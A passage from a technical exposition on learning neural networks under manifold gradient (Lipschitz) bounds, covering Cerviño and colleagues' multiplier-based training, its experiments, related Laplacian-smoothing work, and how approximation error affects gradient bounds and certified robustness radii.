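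Cerviño and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true integral as $N$ grows if $t$ shrinks as $N^{-1/(d+2+\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is any positive number. At this rate, $t$ shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. Halving it takes a little over 16 times as many samples for $d=2$ and more than four million times as many for $d=20$.

### The training loop

Training alternates between the network and the multipliers:

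1. With the multipliers fixed, take one or more gradient steps that lower the sum of $\mu$ times the average loss and the weighted gradient penalty.
2. Add $\eta_\mu$ times the average loss minus $\epsilon$ to $\mu$, and set $\mu$ to zero if the result is negative.
3. For each sample $x_i$, find the steepest slope to any of its neighbours, $\max_z |f(x_i)-f(z)|/d(x_i,z)$. Add $\eta_\lambda$ times the square of this slope to $\lambda(x_i)$.
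4. Replace the multipliers with the closest set of non-negative numbers that adds up to $N$.

The step sizes are $\eta_\mu$ and $\eta_\lambda$. The multiplier $\mu$ rises when the loss is above its limit, which puts more weight on fitting the data relative to smoothness, and falls when the loss is below the limit.

Suppose that there are three samples with multipliers $(1,1,1)$ and squared gradients $(4,1,1)$, and that $\eta_\lambda=0.3$. Step 3 gives

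$$(1,1,1)+0.3\,(4,1,1)=(2.2,\,1.3,\,1.3).$$

These add up to 4.8 instead of 3. Subtracting 0.6 from each gives the closest set with the right total, $(1.6,0.7,0.7)$. The weighted average of the squared gradients rises from 2 to 2.6.

If the network stayed the same, further updates would give $(2.2,0.4,0.4)$, then $(2.8,0.1,0.1)$, then $(3,0,0)$. The penalty would then be 4, the largest squared gradient. But the network changes between updates, so flattening its steepest point may make another point the steepest, and the weight then begins to move to that point.

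Cerviño and colleagues also mention rescaling the multipliers to the right total instead of projecting them in step 4, but this gives a different result. With the same fixed gradients, the rescaled multipliers converge to values proportional to the squared gradients, here $(2,0.5,0.5)$, and the penalty settles at 3, below the maximum of 4.

Step 1 has two versions. One penalises the gradient estimates, and the other uses the point-cloud Laplacian, which takes less computation. Both update the multipliers in the same way. The user must also choose the distance $d(x_i,z)$. For physical systems, Cerviño and colleagues suggest the work needed to get from one state to another, and for images they suggest a perceptual distance, which reflects how different two images look.

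The steepest slope between sampled neighbours can underestimate the network's Lipschitz constant, since the function can be steeper between the samples. Khan and colleagues note that the target $L$ in their own penalty on sampled pairs would be the true constant only if the penalty reached zero over infinitely many samples. They also note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so a fast general method probably does not exist.

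### Multipliers that break the conditions of the proof

The proof that the Laplacian estimate converges requires $w$ to stay between two positive constants on $M$ and to have bounded first and second derivatives. Optimal multipliers usually don't meet these conditions because they are zero wherever the gradient is below its maximum.

Suppose the manifold is the interval from 0 to 3, and the loss limit forces $f$ to pass through $f(0)=0$, $f(1)=1$ and $f(3)=1.5$. The average slope must be 1 on the first stretch and 0.25 on the second, so the smallest possible $L$ is 1. The optimal $w$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and zero elsewhere, since any weight on the flatter stretch would lower the dual value. So $w$ has no positive lower bound and is discontinuous at 1.

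The missing weight also affects training, because the penalty doesn't restrict $f$ between 1 and 3, where $w=0$. There, $f$ could oscillate steeply without increasing the penalty. The next multiplier update would then put weight back on the steep samples, which is one reason the multipliers may keep changing instead of converging. Keeping 10% of the weight between 1 and 3 would make the penalty restrict $f$ there, but it would lower the dual value from 1 to about 0.91.

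In two dimensions the upper bound on $w$ can fail too. Suppose two points in the plane are 2 apart and have labels $+1$ and $-1$. The smallest possible Lipschitz constant is again 1. Any function that achieves it must have slope 1 along the whole segment between the points, but it can be flatter everywhere else. All the weight therefore lies on the segment, which has zero area, so no ordinary density can describe $w$.

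Mathematicians have found similar concentration in other problems. *Transverse Measures and Best Lipschitz and Least Gradient Maps* (2020) studies maps with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. The set where such a map stretches distances most is a geodesic lamination, a set made up of geodesics that do not cross, and the measures associated with the map lie on a lamination of this kind. *Nonlocal Lagrange multipliers and transport densities* (2022) looks for the multiplier of a gradient constraint in a space that includes objects more general than functions.

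Spreading the labels out can prevent the most extreme concentration of the multiplier. *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti, 2020) proves for a closely related problem that the multiplier is an ordinary integrable function when the data have a density and the loss is strictly convex. That multiplier is still zero wherever the constraint is inactive, so it has a positive lower bound only if the slope is at its limit everywhere.

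Cerviño and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions on the multipliers "might be difficult to secure in practice". The version of step 1 that uses gradient estimates doesn't need these conditions, but it takes more computation. Even in the Laplacian version, step 3 measures slopes directly, so a steep sample still gains weight when the Laplacian estimate is poor. But there is no proof that the penalty in step 1 is close to the integral it replaces. The experiments have to show whether this matters in practice, and all of them use a point-cloud Laplacian.

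### Two moons

The first experiment is the half-moon problem, with one labelled and 200 unlabelled points in each moon. The network has 64 hidden units and must classify the unlabelled points.

Cerviño and colleagues increased the kernel width $t$ step by step, which added false connections between the moons. They then checked whether each method still classified every point correctly. Some of their results follow.

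| $t$ | Connections between the moons | Average penalty | Largest-gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0 | All correct | All correct |
| 0.005 | 2 | Errors | All correct |
| 0.010 | 42 | Errors | All correct |
| 0.019 | 217 | Errors | All correct |
| 0.020 | 251 | Errors | Errors |

With no false connections, each moon can have a constant output, so both methods succeed. The average penalty fails with only two false connections, while the gradient bound still works with 217. This is useful because graphs built from real data often contain false connections.

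The reason for the difference is less clear. Cerviño and colleagues say that their method makes the output change sharply where the moons are farthest apart. But minimising the largest slope does not by itself favour a sharp change, because the function with the smallest possible maximum slope changes at a constant rate along the shortest path between two labelled points. The sharp change may come from the network or from how training adjusts the multipliers. Cerviño and colleagues also report only one weight for the average penalty, 0.5, and a different weight might have worked better.

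### Robots and navigation

Two experiments use measurements from real robots. In one, an iRobot Packbot made turns on grass and on pavement. A physical model predicted its motion, and the network learned to use the robot's speeds to predict the size and variability of the model's error. The grass data had 170 training and 25 test trajectories, and the pavement data had 200 and 24.

In the other, a 32-gram Crazyflie quadrotor took off and flew in circles of radius 0.5 metres. The network received the quadrotor's position, velocity and acceleration and predicted its position and velocity 1/500 of a second later. The network was trained on one 12-second flight of 6,000 measurements and tested on another. The table shows the test errors.

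| Training method | Packbot, grass | Packbot, pavement | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 0.0120 | 0.00666 |
| Ambient regularisation | 0.31 | 0.0065 | 0.00734 |
| Average manifold penalty | 0.38 | 0.0045 | 0.00625 |
| Largest-gradient bound | 0.25 | 0.0032 | 0.00237 |

Training with the gradient bound reduced the error by 40% on grass, 73% on pavement and 64% for the quadrotor compared with ordinary training, and it gave the lowest error in every column. However, the Packbot test sets are small, the quadrotor result comes from a single test flight, and the results don't include a measure of variation between training runs.

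The comparison with ambient regularisation is also limited, because Cerviño and colleagues used weight decay as the ambient method. Weight decay shrinks the network's weights, which tends to lower the ambient Lipschitz constant but doesn't bound it at a chosen value. The results are therefore little evidence of how a network with a true ambient bound would perform.

In the fourth experiment, a simulated agent in a 20-by-10 room has to reach a goal without hitting the walls or obstacles. The labelled data were the correct velocities along two shortest paths, and the unlabelled data were a grid of points covering the free space. From 100 random starting points, the agent reached the goal 94 times with the gradient bound, 85 times with ordinary training, 77 times with the average manifold penalty and 66 times with ambient regularisation. The gradient bound's lead over ordinary training is about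 two standard errors if the starting points were drawn separately for each method.

Ambient regularisation did badly because two points on opposite sides of a wall are close in a straight line but often need different velocities. The multipliers were largest near the corners of the obstacles, where the agent has to turn sharply. This concentration makes the Laplacian estimate hard to justify, but the method still had the best results.

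All four experiments measure how well the network predicts or acts on ordinary inputs. They show that the method can improve generalisation, especially with few labels, but they don't test the network against adversarial perturbations or report its largest gradient after training.

### Laplacian smoothing in the ambient space

Krishnan and colleagues had earlier used a Lipschitz constraint specifically for robustness. Their main optimisation problem minimises the average loss over all functions whose ambient Lipschitz constant is at most a fixed bound $\alpha$. The problem doesn't involve a neural network, so it is convex and has a unique solution.

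The solution satisfies a Poisson equation, the kind of equation that also describes steady heat flow:

$$\frac1p\,\nabla\cdot(p\,\lambda\,\nabla f)=g_f.$$

Here $g_f(x)$ is the average derivative of the loss with respect to the output at $x$. For half the squared error, it is $f(x)$ minus the average label at $x$. The left-hand side smooths $f$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing at each point. In a region where the slope is below $\alpha$, $\lambda$ is zero and $f$ equals the average label.

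For example, let the data be uniform on a long interval, with label $-1$ to the left of zero and $+1$ to the right. The best function with a slope of at most $\alpha$ is a ramp, $f(x)=\alpha x$, for $|x|\le1/\alpha$, and it matches the labels exactly outside that range. The multiplier on the ramp is

$$\lambda(x)=\frac{(1-\alpha|x|)^2}{2\alpha^2}.$$

It is largest at the jump in the labels and falls to zero at both ends of the ramp. A penalty on the average squared gradient would also pull $f$ away from the labels beyond the ramp.

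To compute a solution, Krishnan and colleagues choose $n$ points $X_1,\dots,X_n$ as the vertices of a graph and give each vertex its own output $v_i$. They require

$$|v_i-v_j|\le\alpha\,\|X_i-X_j\|$$

for every edge, then alternate between updating the outputs and the multipliers. Because the graph problem is convex, this procedure converges to its solution.

The experiments connect each vertex only to its nearest neighbours. The constraints then limit the difference between two outputs to $\alpha$ times the length of the shortest path through the graph. When the graph follows the data closely, this length approximates the geodesic distance. The tested version is therefore closer to a manifold bound than the original ambient problem is.

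A test input gets the output of its nearest vertex. The resulting function is constant around each vertex and jumps between vertices, so it is not Lipschitz. A guarantee for every input would require smoother interpolation between vertices.

They tested the method on MNIST with 5,000 vertices, each connected to its five nearest neighbours. Raising $\alpha$ improved accuracy and confidence until about $\alpha=175$, above which the constraint had no effect. Raising $\alpha$ also made the outputs change more under bounded perturbations. This is direct evidence that a tighter bound reduces sensitivity, which the experiments of Cerviño and colleagues do not provide.

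But robustness depends on the margin as well as the slope, and a smaller $\alpha$ also lowered confidence. The MNIST measurements track changes in the outputs, not in the predicted labels, so the certified radius may not have improved. The problem is clearer in a two-dimensional test on a checkerboard pattern, where Krishnan and colleagues allowed a higher loss in exchange for a smaller Lipschitz constant. As the allowed loss rose, accuracy at first stayed at 93%, but confidence fell steadily towards 50%. When the extra loss reached 0.25, accuracy dropped to 54%.

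In that test they solved a second problem, minimising the Lipschitz constant subject to a limit on the loss, as Cerviño and colleagues later did. They replace the largest gradient with the $p$-norm, the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power. They prove that the solutions approach the smallest possible Lipschitz constant as $p$ grows, and they use the solution for each $p$ as the starting point for the next. Cerviño and colleagues object that a small $p$ gives a poor estimate of the largest gradient and a large one makes the computation unstable. Their variable $\rho$ removes the need to choose $p$ but requires a separate multiplier for every sample.

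### Later methods

The closest later work, *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026), extends the use of pointwise constraints but does not bound gradients. It requires a network's loss to stay below a limit on almost every example. It also finds that multipliers can concentrate on very few points, and gives a simple case where this makes learning slow.

Suppose $\theta$ must be as close to 1 as possible, subject to $\theta\le x$ for almost every value of a random number $x$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $\theta=0$, and the multiplier is concentrated entirely at $x=0$. A learner with $N$ samples can enforce the constraint only at those samples, so it sets $\theta$ to the smallest one. If $x$ is uniform, 1,000 samples give $\theta$ of about 0.001. If the probability of a value below $x$ is close to $e^{-1/x}$, 1,000 samples give about 0.14, and a million give about 0.07.

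The proposed remedy caps every multiplier at some number $\gamma$. Boero and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to allowing constraint violations with a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit, which tends to relax the constraints at only a few points. They tested the method on predicting whether a team of AI agents would solve a coding task. Compared with ordinary training, it improved accuracy by 10.0% on the less common of two task sources and reduced it by 0.7% on the other.

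A cap would also restore the upper bound that the Laplacian proof needs, though not the positive lower bound or the bounded derivatives. But it would weaken the gradient guarantee, because with $\lambda\le\gamma$ the penalty is at most the average squared gradient over the steepest fraction $1/\gamma$ of the data. For example, the earlier function on the circle is flat except on 1% of the circumference, where its slope is 10. With $\gamma=10$, its penalty would be at most 10, although its largest squared gradient is 100.

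Later graph methods have followed the $p$-norm approach. *Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Segregated Lipschitz Learning* (2024) spreads a few labels over a graph using the infinity Laplacian, which corresponds to letting $p$ go to infinity. The method produces outputs for the points in the graph rather than a network that accepts new inputs.

Murari and colleagues build the bound into the network's layers, so they don't need multipliers or a Laplacian estimate. They also test their classifiers on the Poincaré disk, a model of hyperbolic space, and find them robust to perturbations measured by hyperbolic distance. The experiments on moons and robots don't include such a test.

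## What approximation error does to a gradient bound

Suppose that an ideal function $\varphi$ meets the gradient bound $L$ everywhere on $M$, and that a network $f$ approximates it. Two numbers measure how close they are. The value error $\nu_0$ is the largest difference between their outputs on $M$, and the gradient error $\nu_1$ is the largest difference between their manifold gradients:

$$\nu_0=\sup_{z\in M}|\varphi(z)-f(z)|,\qquad \nu_1=\sup_{z\in M}\|\nabla_M\varphi(z)-\nabla_M f(z)\|.$$

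The network then meets the bound $L+\nu_1$. Knowing that $\nu_0$ is small doesn't help to limit this number.

### Small value error, large gradient error

Let $\varphi$ be zero everywhere on a line, and let

$$f(x)=\nu\sin\frac{x}{\nu^2}$$

for some small $\nu$. The output of $f$ is always within $\nu$ of zero, but its slope is $\cos(x/\nu^2)/\nu$, which equals $1/\nu$ at $x=0$. With $\nu=0.01$, the outputs differ by at most 0.01 and the slope reaches 100. Making $\nu$ smaller improves the approximation in value and makes it worse in gradient. The same function works on the unit circle, with $x$ as the angle, whenever $1/\nu^2$ is a whole number.

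More generally, $\nu_0\sin(\nu_1x/\nu_0)$ differs from zero by at most $\nu_0$ in value and $\nu_1$ in slope, and it reaches both limits. Any pair of positive errors in value and slope is therefore possible on a line.

Value error does limit gradient error if the difference $g=f-\varphi$ cannot bend sharply. Suppose that the second derivative of $g$ along any geodesic has size at most $H$. Take a point where $g$ has slope $g'$ along a geodesic, and compare the values of $g$ a distance $h$ ahead and a distance $h$ behind. They differ by $2hg'$, give or take $Hh^2$. Since $g$ stays between $-\nu_0$ and $\nu_0$, they also differ by at most $2\nu_0$, so

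$$2h|g'|\le 2\nu_0+Hh^2.$$

If the geodesic extends far enough in both directions, choosing $h=\sqrt{2\nu_0/H}$ gives

$$\nu_1\le\sqrt{2H\nu_0}.$$

With $H=2$ and $\nu_0=0.01$, the gradient error is at most 0.2. Halving this bound requires reducing the value error to a quarter. For the sine function, $H$ is $1/\nu^3$, so the formula gives only a bound of $\sqrt2/\nu$. For ReLU networks, the formula generally gives no bound, because the slope jumps at the corners.

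Cerviño and colleagues assume a much stronger link when they extend their theory to finite samples. They require the gradients of any two networks in the class to differ, at every point, by at most a constant $G$ times the difference between their outputs. This can fail for networks with smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, although they say it holds for them. For example, $\tanh(x)$ and $\tanh(-x)$ are both networks with one hidden unit. Both equal zero at $x=0$, but their slopes there are 1 and $-1$, so no finite $G$ satisfies the assumption. The results below do not use it.

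### Constraints on a loss need only the values

Approximation error is easier to handle when a constraint bounds a loss instead of a gradient. Let $K_\ell$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the output, so that a change in the output changes the loss by at most $K_\ell$ times as much. For the absolute error, $K_\ell=1$. Replacing $\varphi$ with $f$ then changes the loss on any example by at most $K_\ell\nu_0$, however steep $f$ is.

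A constraint on the average loss requires even less. The average loss changes by at most $K_\ell$ times the mean difference between the outputs, so large errors on a few inputs have little effect on it. For example, an output error of 1 on 1% of the data changes the average absolute error by at most 0.01. *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that this mean difference is small. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the same assumption and extends the theory to non-convex losses.

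Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, also allow constraints on the loss of almost every individual example. The 1% of inputs with an error of 1 could then break the constraint, so Chamon and Ribeiro require the outputs to be close at every input. They used such a constraint to keep a model's predictions of people's incomes from depending on gender. Reversing the recorded gender changed about 8% of a small network's predictions on the test data when it was trained without the constraint, while the constrained network was insensitive to gender on more than 99% of that data.

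The income constraint compares the outputs at two given inputs, so small value errors can change the comparison only a little. A gradient constraint compares outputs at inputs arbitrarily close together and divides the difference by their distance. If the inputs are a distance $t$ apart, value errors can change this ratio by as much as $2\nu_0/t$, which grows without limit as $t$ shrinks.

| Constraint | Error that must be small | Largest effect on the constrained quantity |
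|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Mean value error | $K_\ell$ times the mean value error |
| Loss on every example | $\nu_0$ | $K_\ell\nu_0$ |
| Manifold gradient at every point | $\nu_1$ | $\nu_1$ |

### One tolerance for both errors

Cerviño and colleagues assume that a single tolerance $\nu$ bounds both approximation errors, so $\nu_0\le\nu$ and $\nu_1\le\nu$. The ideal function can be any weighted average of networks in the class, or a limit of such averages.

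Allowing averages makes the set of ideal functions convex, which the theory of multipliers requires. The network class is usually not convex. For example, the average of two networks with 64 hidden units each is a network with 128, and a network with 64 usually cannot represent it exactly.

The assumption requires a network within $\nu$ of the ideal function "for each $\nu>0$" while keeping the set of allowed weights fixed and compact. Taken literally, this is too strong. If we choose weights for $\nu=1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$, compactness means that some of these choices converge to weights that are also allowed. The network with those weights equals the ideal function exactly, which leaves no approximation error to study. The useful version fixes a single $\nu$ for a given network class, as Chamon and Ribeiro do in their own assumption. Both versions assume only that suitable weights exist, not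 that training finds them.

A single tolerance also covers two errors that have different units. The value error $\nu_0$ is in units of output, and the gradient error $\nu_1$ is in units of output per unit of distance, so multiplying every input coordinate by 10 leaves $\nu_0$ unchanged but divides $\nu_1$ by 10. The formulas below therefore keep the errors separate, and setting both to $\nu$ gives the version of Cerviño and colleagues.

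### From the ideal function to the network

At every point $z$ of $M$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\nabla_M f(z)\|\le\|\nabla_M\varphi(z)\|+\|\nabla_M f(z)-\nabla_M\varphi(z)\|\le L+\nu_1.$$

If $\varphi$ meets the bound $L$, the network therefore meets the bound $L+\nu_1$. Its squared gradient is at most

$$(L+\nu_1)^2=L^2+2L\nu_1+\nu_1^2.$$

The two errors alone don't imply a gradient bound smaller than $L+\nu_1$. For example, if $\varphi(x)=Lx$ and $f(x)=Lx+\nu_0\sin(\nu_1x/\nu_0)$ on a line, then $f$ differs from $\varphi$ by at most $\nu_0$ in value and $\nu_1$ in slope, and the slope of $f$ at $x=0$ is exactly $L+\nu_1$.

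The argument holds only if the gradient error is small at every point. If it were small only on average, $f$ could still have narrow spikes, just as it can under a penalty on the average gradient.

The same gradient error matters more when $L$ is small. With $\nu_1=0.1$, a bound of 2 rises to 2.1, an increase of 5%, while a bound of 0.1 doubles to 0.2. This is relevant to the method of Cerviño and colleagues, which minimizes $L$.

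### A missing square root

The squared formula appears in the appendix where Cerviño and colleagues bound the effect of approximation. Let $P^*$ be the smallest squared gradient bound in their ideal problem, so that $L=\sqrt{P^*}$. The squared bound for the network should then be

$$P^*+2\nu\sqrt{P^*}+\nu^2.$$

The February 2023 preprint has $2\nu P^*$ where it should have $2\nu\sqrt{P^*}$. With $P^*=0.04$ and $\nu=0.05$, the correct upper bound is $0.04+0.02+0.0025=0.0625$, while the printed expression gives $0.04+0.004+0.0025=0.0465$.

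Two straight lines show that the lower figure is wrong. On the interval from $-1$ to 1, let $\varphi(x)=0.2x$ and $f(x)=0.25x$. Their outputs differ by at most 0.05 and their slopes by exactly 0.05, so the assumption holds with $\nu=0.05$. But the squared slope of $f$ is 0.0625, which exceeds 0.0465.

The slip comes at the end of the proof, which expands the difference between the two squared gradients at the point where the network is steepest. One term contains the norm of the ideal gradient, which is at most $\sqrt{P^*}$, but the preprint uses $P^*$ instead. The printed expression is therefore too small when $P^*$ is below 1 and larger than necessary when $P^*$ is above 1.

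The preprint also has a sign error in the inequality that uses this result. The gradient terms should widen the possible gap between the network problem and its dual, but as printed they narrow it.

The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023 has the square root. This correction does not affect the main theorem, which in both versions bounds the effect of approximation by an unspecified multiple of $\nu$. It matters to anyone calculating a numerical bound.

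### From the network back to the ideal function

Exchanging $f$ and $\varphi$ in the triangle inequality shows that if the network meets the bound $L$, the ideal function meets $L+\nu_1$. The largest gradients of the two functions therefore differ by at most $\nu_1$. If a network has a slope of 2.5 somewhere and $\nu_1=0.1$, the ideal function must have a slope of at least 2.4 there, so it cannot meet a bound of 2.

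Now suppose that we know only the value error. For any two points $p$ and $q$ of $M$, going from $\varphi(p)$ to $f(p)$, then to $f(q)$, then to $\varphi(q)$ gives

$$|\varphi(p)-\varphi(q)|\le L\,d_M(p,q)+2\nu_0.$$

Dividing by the distance limits the average slope of $\varphi$ between the points to $L+2\nu_0/d_M(p,q)$. The table shows this limit for $L=1$ and $\nu_0=0.01$.

| Distance between the points | Largest change in output | Largest average slope |
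|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 0.021 | 21 |

The inequality is informative when the distance is much larger than $\nu_0/L$, which is 0.01 here. At much shorter distances, nearly all of the allowed change comes from the value error.

The extra term $2\nu_0$ disappears in the limit if every network in a sequence meets the bound $L$ and the value errors shrink to zero. For any fixed pair of points, the term then becomes as small as we like, so $\varphi$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$. This holds even if the networks' gradients don't approach the gradient of $\varphi$. However, the sine example shows that networks can violate a Lipschitz bound that their limit satisfies.

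Eckstein (2020), in *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions*, uses this argument to handle the corners of ReLU networks by bounding the gradient of a slightly smoothed network. If the smoothing changes the output by at most $\lambda$, the original network's outputs at two points can differ by at most $2\lambda$ more than the smoothed network's. Reducing the smoothing to zero removes the extra term.

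### Tightening the bound and rescaling the network

If the network itself has to meet the bound $L$, we can allow for the gradient error by requiring the ideal function to meet the tighter bound $L-\nu_1$. The network then meets the bound $(L-\nu_1)+\nu_1=L$. This is only possible if $\nu_1$ is smaller than $L$. The tighter bound also leaves fewer ideal functions to choose from, so the best one may fit the data less well.

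Alternatively, we can multiply the finished network by

$$\frac{L}{L+\nu_1}.$$

This lowers the bound on its gradient from $L+\nu_1$ to $L$ and requires changing only the last layer. But it shrinks every output. With $L=2$ and $\nu_1=0.4$, the factor is 5/6, so an output of 1 that matched its label becomes 0.83, and the absolute error on that example rises from 0 to 0.17. The rescaled network may therefore exceed a limit on the loss that the original network met.

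Eckstein combines the two ideas by shrinking the target before approximating it. For $L=1$, on a region scaled so that the target stays between $-1$ and 1, the proof allows a total value error of $e$ and divides it as follows:

1. Multiply the target by $1-e/2$. This changes its values by at most $e/2$ and reduces its Lipschitz constant to $1-e/2$.
2. Replace the result with a smooth function. This adds a value error of at most $e/4$ and raises the Lipschitz constant to at most $1-e/4$.
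3. Approximate the smooth function with a network, accurately enough that the value error grows by at most $e/4$ and the Lipschitz constant by at most $e/4$.

The network is within $e$ of the target and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The shrinking in step 1 uses half of the allowed value error. Since $e$ can be as small as we like, large enough networks with one hidden layer can approximate any Lipschitz function on a bounded region without exceeding its Lipschitz constant. The proof covers ReLU and every continuously differentiable activation that is not a polynomial. It concerns the ambient Lipschitz constant, but the same division of the error works on a manifold if networks can approximate manifold gradients.

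Step 3 relies on theorems that bound the error in each partial derivative separately. If each of the $D$ partial derivatives is accurate to within $\delta$, the error in the ambient gradient can be as large as $\delta\sqrt D$. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt D$ is about 55, so guaranteeing $\nu_1\le0.1$ this way would require every partial derivative to be accurate to within 0.0018. The error in the manifold gradient can be smaller, because projecting a vector onto the tangent directions never makes it longer.

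### The loss limit needs room too

Cerviño and colleagues minimise $L$ instead of fixing it, so they don't need to tighten the gradient bound. The gradient error makes the smallest $L$ they can reach somewhat larger. But their limit $\epsilon$ on the average loss is fixed, so the ideal function has to meet the stricter limit $\epsilon-K_\ell\nu_0$ to ensure that the network meets $\epsilon$.

Value error can still raise the gradient bound. Suppose that $M$ is a segment of length 2 with the label $-1$ at one end and $+1$ at the other, and that the loss is the absolute error. A function with slope $L\le1$ can output $-L$ and $L$ at the ends, which gives an average loss of $1-L$. If $\epsilon=0.2$, the smallest possible $L$ is 0.8. With a value error of 0.03, the ideal function's loss can be at most 0.17, which raises the smallest possible $L$ to 0.83. Adding the gradient error gives the network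 a bound of $0.83+\nu_1$.

The multiplier $\mu$ of the loss constraint is the rate at which the smallest squared bound rises as the limit becomes stricter. In the example the squared bound is $(1-\epsilon)^2$, so at the stricter limit $\mu=2(0.83)=1.66$. The squared bound can therefore rise by at most $1.66\times0.03$, or about 0.050. It rises from 0.640 to 0.689. A loss limit that is hard to meet has a large multiplier, so even a small value error can then raise the squared bound substantially.

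The 2020 paper by Chamon and colleagues has a similar formula for problems that minimise one average loss while limiting others. If every loss has Lipschitz constant $K_\ell$ and the mean value error is at most $\nu$, approximation costs at most

$$\Big(1+\sum_i\lambda_i\Big)K_\ell\,\nu,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the multipliers of the tightened constraints. The 1 accounts for the error in the loss being minimised, and the sum accounts for tightening the limits on the others.

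There may be no room to tighten the loss limit $\epsilon$. Cerviño and colleagues assume that some network has an average loss strictly below $\epsilon-K_\ell\nu$. They also discuss setting $\epsilon=0$, which describes networks that fit the data perfectly. But the losses they use are never negative, so no network can have an average loss below $-K_\ell\nu$, or even below zero. Their theorems, as stated, therefore do not cover this case.

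### Building the bound into the network

Some networks satisfy the bound by construction, so only the value error remains. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) limits the size of each layer's weights and uses an activation called GroupSort, which sorts the outputs of the hidden units in pairs. Every such network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the paper proves that these networks can approximate any function with that property.

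The proof shows that for any two of these networks, a third can compute the larger of their outputs at every input, and another can compute the smaller. Neither operation can raise the Lipschitz constant above 1. By repeating these operations, we can combine networks that match the target at a few points into one that is close to it everywhere, without ever comparing gradients.

*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves the same kind of result for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. One version allows any number of layers and hidden units, and another keeps the number of hidden units fixed.

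These results show that a small gradient error is sufficient to preserve a gradient bound, but not necessary. Suppose the target is zero and the network is a zigzag of height 0.01 whose slope alternates between 1 and $-1$. The gradient error is 1, but the network still meets a gradient bound of 1.

However, both papers bound the ambient Lipschitz constant, so their networks cannot approximate functions that need a large constant, such as the position along the horseshoe.

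### What happens to the certified radius

Approximation reduces the certified radius in two ways. The network's margin can be smaller than that of the ideal function by up to $\nu_0$, and its gradient bound can be larger by up to $\nu_1$. The guaranteed radius is therefore

$$\frac{|\varphi(x)|-\nu_0}{L+\nu_1}$$

when $|\varphi(x)|$ is larger than $\nu_0$. If it is smaller, the network may not even agree with the ideal function about the class of $x$.

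Let $M$ be a long curve and $s$ the position along it. Suppose $\varphi(s)=2s$ between $s=-0.5$ and $s=0.5$, and $\varphi$ is $-1$ to the left of this interval and 1 to the right, with slightly rounded corners. Then $L=2$, and at $s=0.3$ the ideal function has a margin of 0.6 and a certified radius of 0.3. Let $\nu_0=0.03$ and $\nu_1=0.4$. The smaller margin alone would reduce the radius to $0.57/2=0.285$, and the larger gradient bound alone would reduce it to $0.6/2.4=0.25$. Together they reduce it to $0.57/2.4$, or about 0.238, which is 21% less than the ideal radius.

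The next table adds the two repairs and a second point, $s=0.8$, where the ideal output is 1. For tightening, we assume that the new ideal function has slope 1.6 instead of 2 and that networks can approximate it with the same errors.

| Function | Radius at $s=0.3$ | Radius at $s=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal function | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Network without repair | 0.238 | 0.404 |
| Rescaled network | 0.238 | 0.404 |
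| Network with tightened bound | 0.225 | 0.485 |

Rescaling doesn't change the radius, but it is useful when something else requires the bound $L$, as with the critic in a Wasserstein GAN. Tightening does change the radius. At $s=0.3$, the ideal output falls from 0.6 to 0.48, which reduces the radius more than the lower gradient bound increases it. At $s=0.8$, the ideal output is still 1, so the network recovers most of the lost radius.

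The value error alone can give a better certificate. If $\varphi(x)$ is positive and $x'$ is another point of $M$, then

$$f(x')\ge\varphi(x')-\nu_0\ge\varphi(x)-L\,d_M(x,x')-\nu_0.$$

The network's decision therefore cannot change within a distance of $(|\varphi(x)|-\nu_0)/L$, which is 0.285 at $s=0.3$. This certificate doesn't depend on $\nu_1$. A network can be very steep without being fragile, as long as its outputs stay close to those of a smooth function with a good margin. For example, $0.5+0.01\sin(10{,}000x)$ reaches a slope of 100 but is always positive.

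This certificate requires the ideal output $\varphi(x)$, but in practice we usually know only the network's output $f(x)$. Since $|\varphi(x)|$ could be as low as $|f(x)|-\nu_0$, the value error gives a radius of $(|f(x)|-2\nu_0)/L$, while the gradient error gives $|f(x)|/(L+\nu_1)$. With the same numbers as before, the two radii are as follows.

| Network output | Radius from the gradient error | Radius from the value error |
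|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.021 | None |
| 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| 0.36 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.57 | 0.238 | 0.255 |
| 1.00 | 0.417 | 0.470 |

Both certificates are valid, so we can use the larger one. The gradient error gives the larger radius up to a distance of $2\nu_0/\nu_1$, here 0.15, and the value error gives the larger radius beyond that. Approximating the gradient closely therefore matters most for inputs near the decision boundary. It also matters when the output is something like a robot's velocity, where even small, rapid changes can cause problems.

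## How large a network must be to keep the bound

If an ideal function meets the gradient bound $L$, its network approximation meets the bound $L+\nu_1$, where $\nu_1$ is the gradient error. A larger network can make $\nu_1$ smaller. The size needed for a given $\nu_1$ depends mostly on the manifold's dimension $d$ and the ideal function's smoothness.

If the ideal function has $k$ bounded derivatives, we can divide the manifold into cells of width $h$ and fit a polynomial of degree $k-1$ in each one. By Taylor's theorem, the error is of order $h^k$ in value and $h^{k-1}$ in gradient. Keeping the value error below $\varepsilon$ takes cells of width about $\varepsilon^{1/k}$, but keeping the gradient error below $\varepsilon$ too takes narrower cells, of width about $\varepsilon^{1/(k-1)}$. The number of cells is about $h^{-d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the manifold, so controlling the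 gradient takes many more cells when $d$ is large.

### The cost of matching gradients

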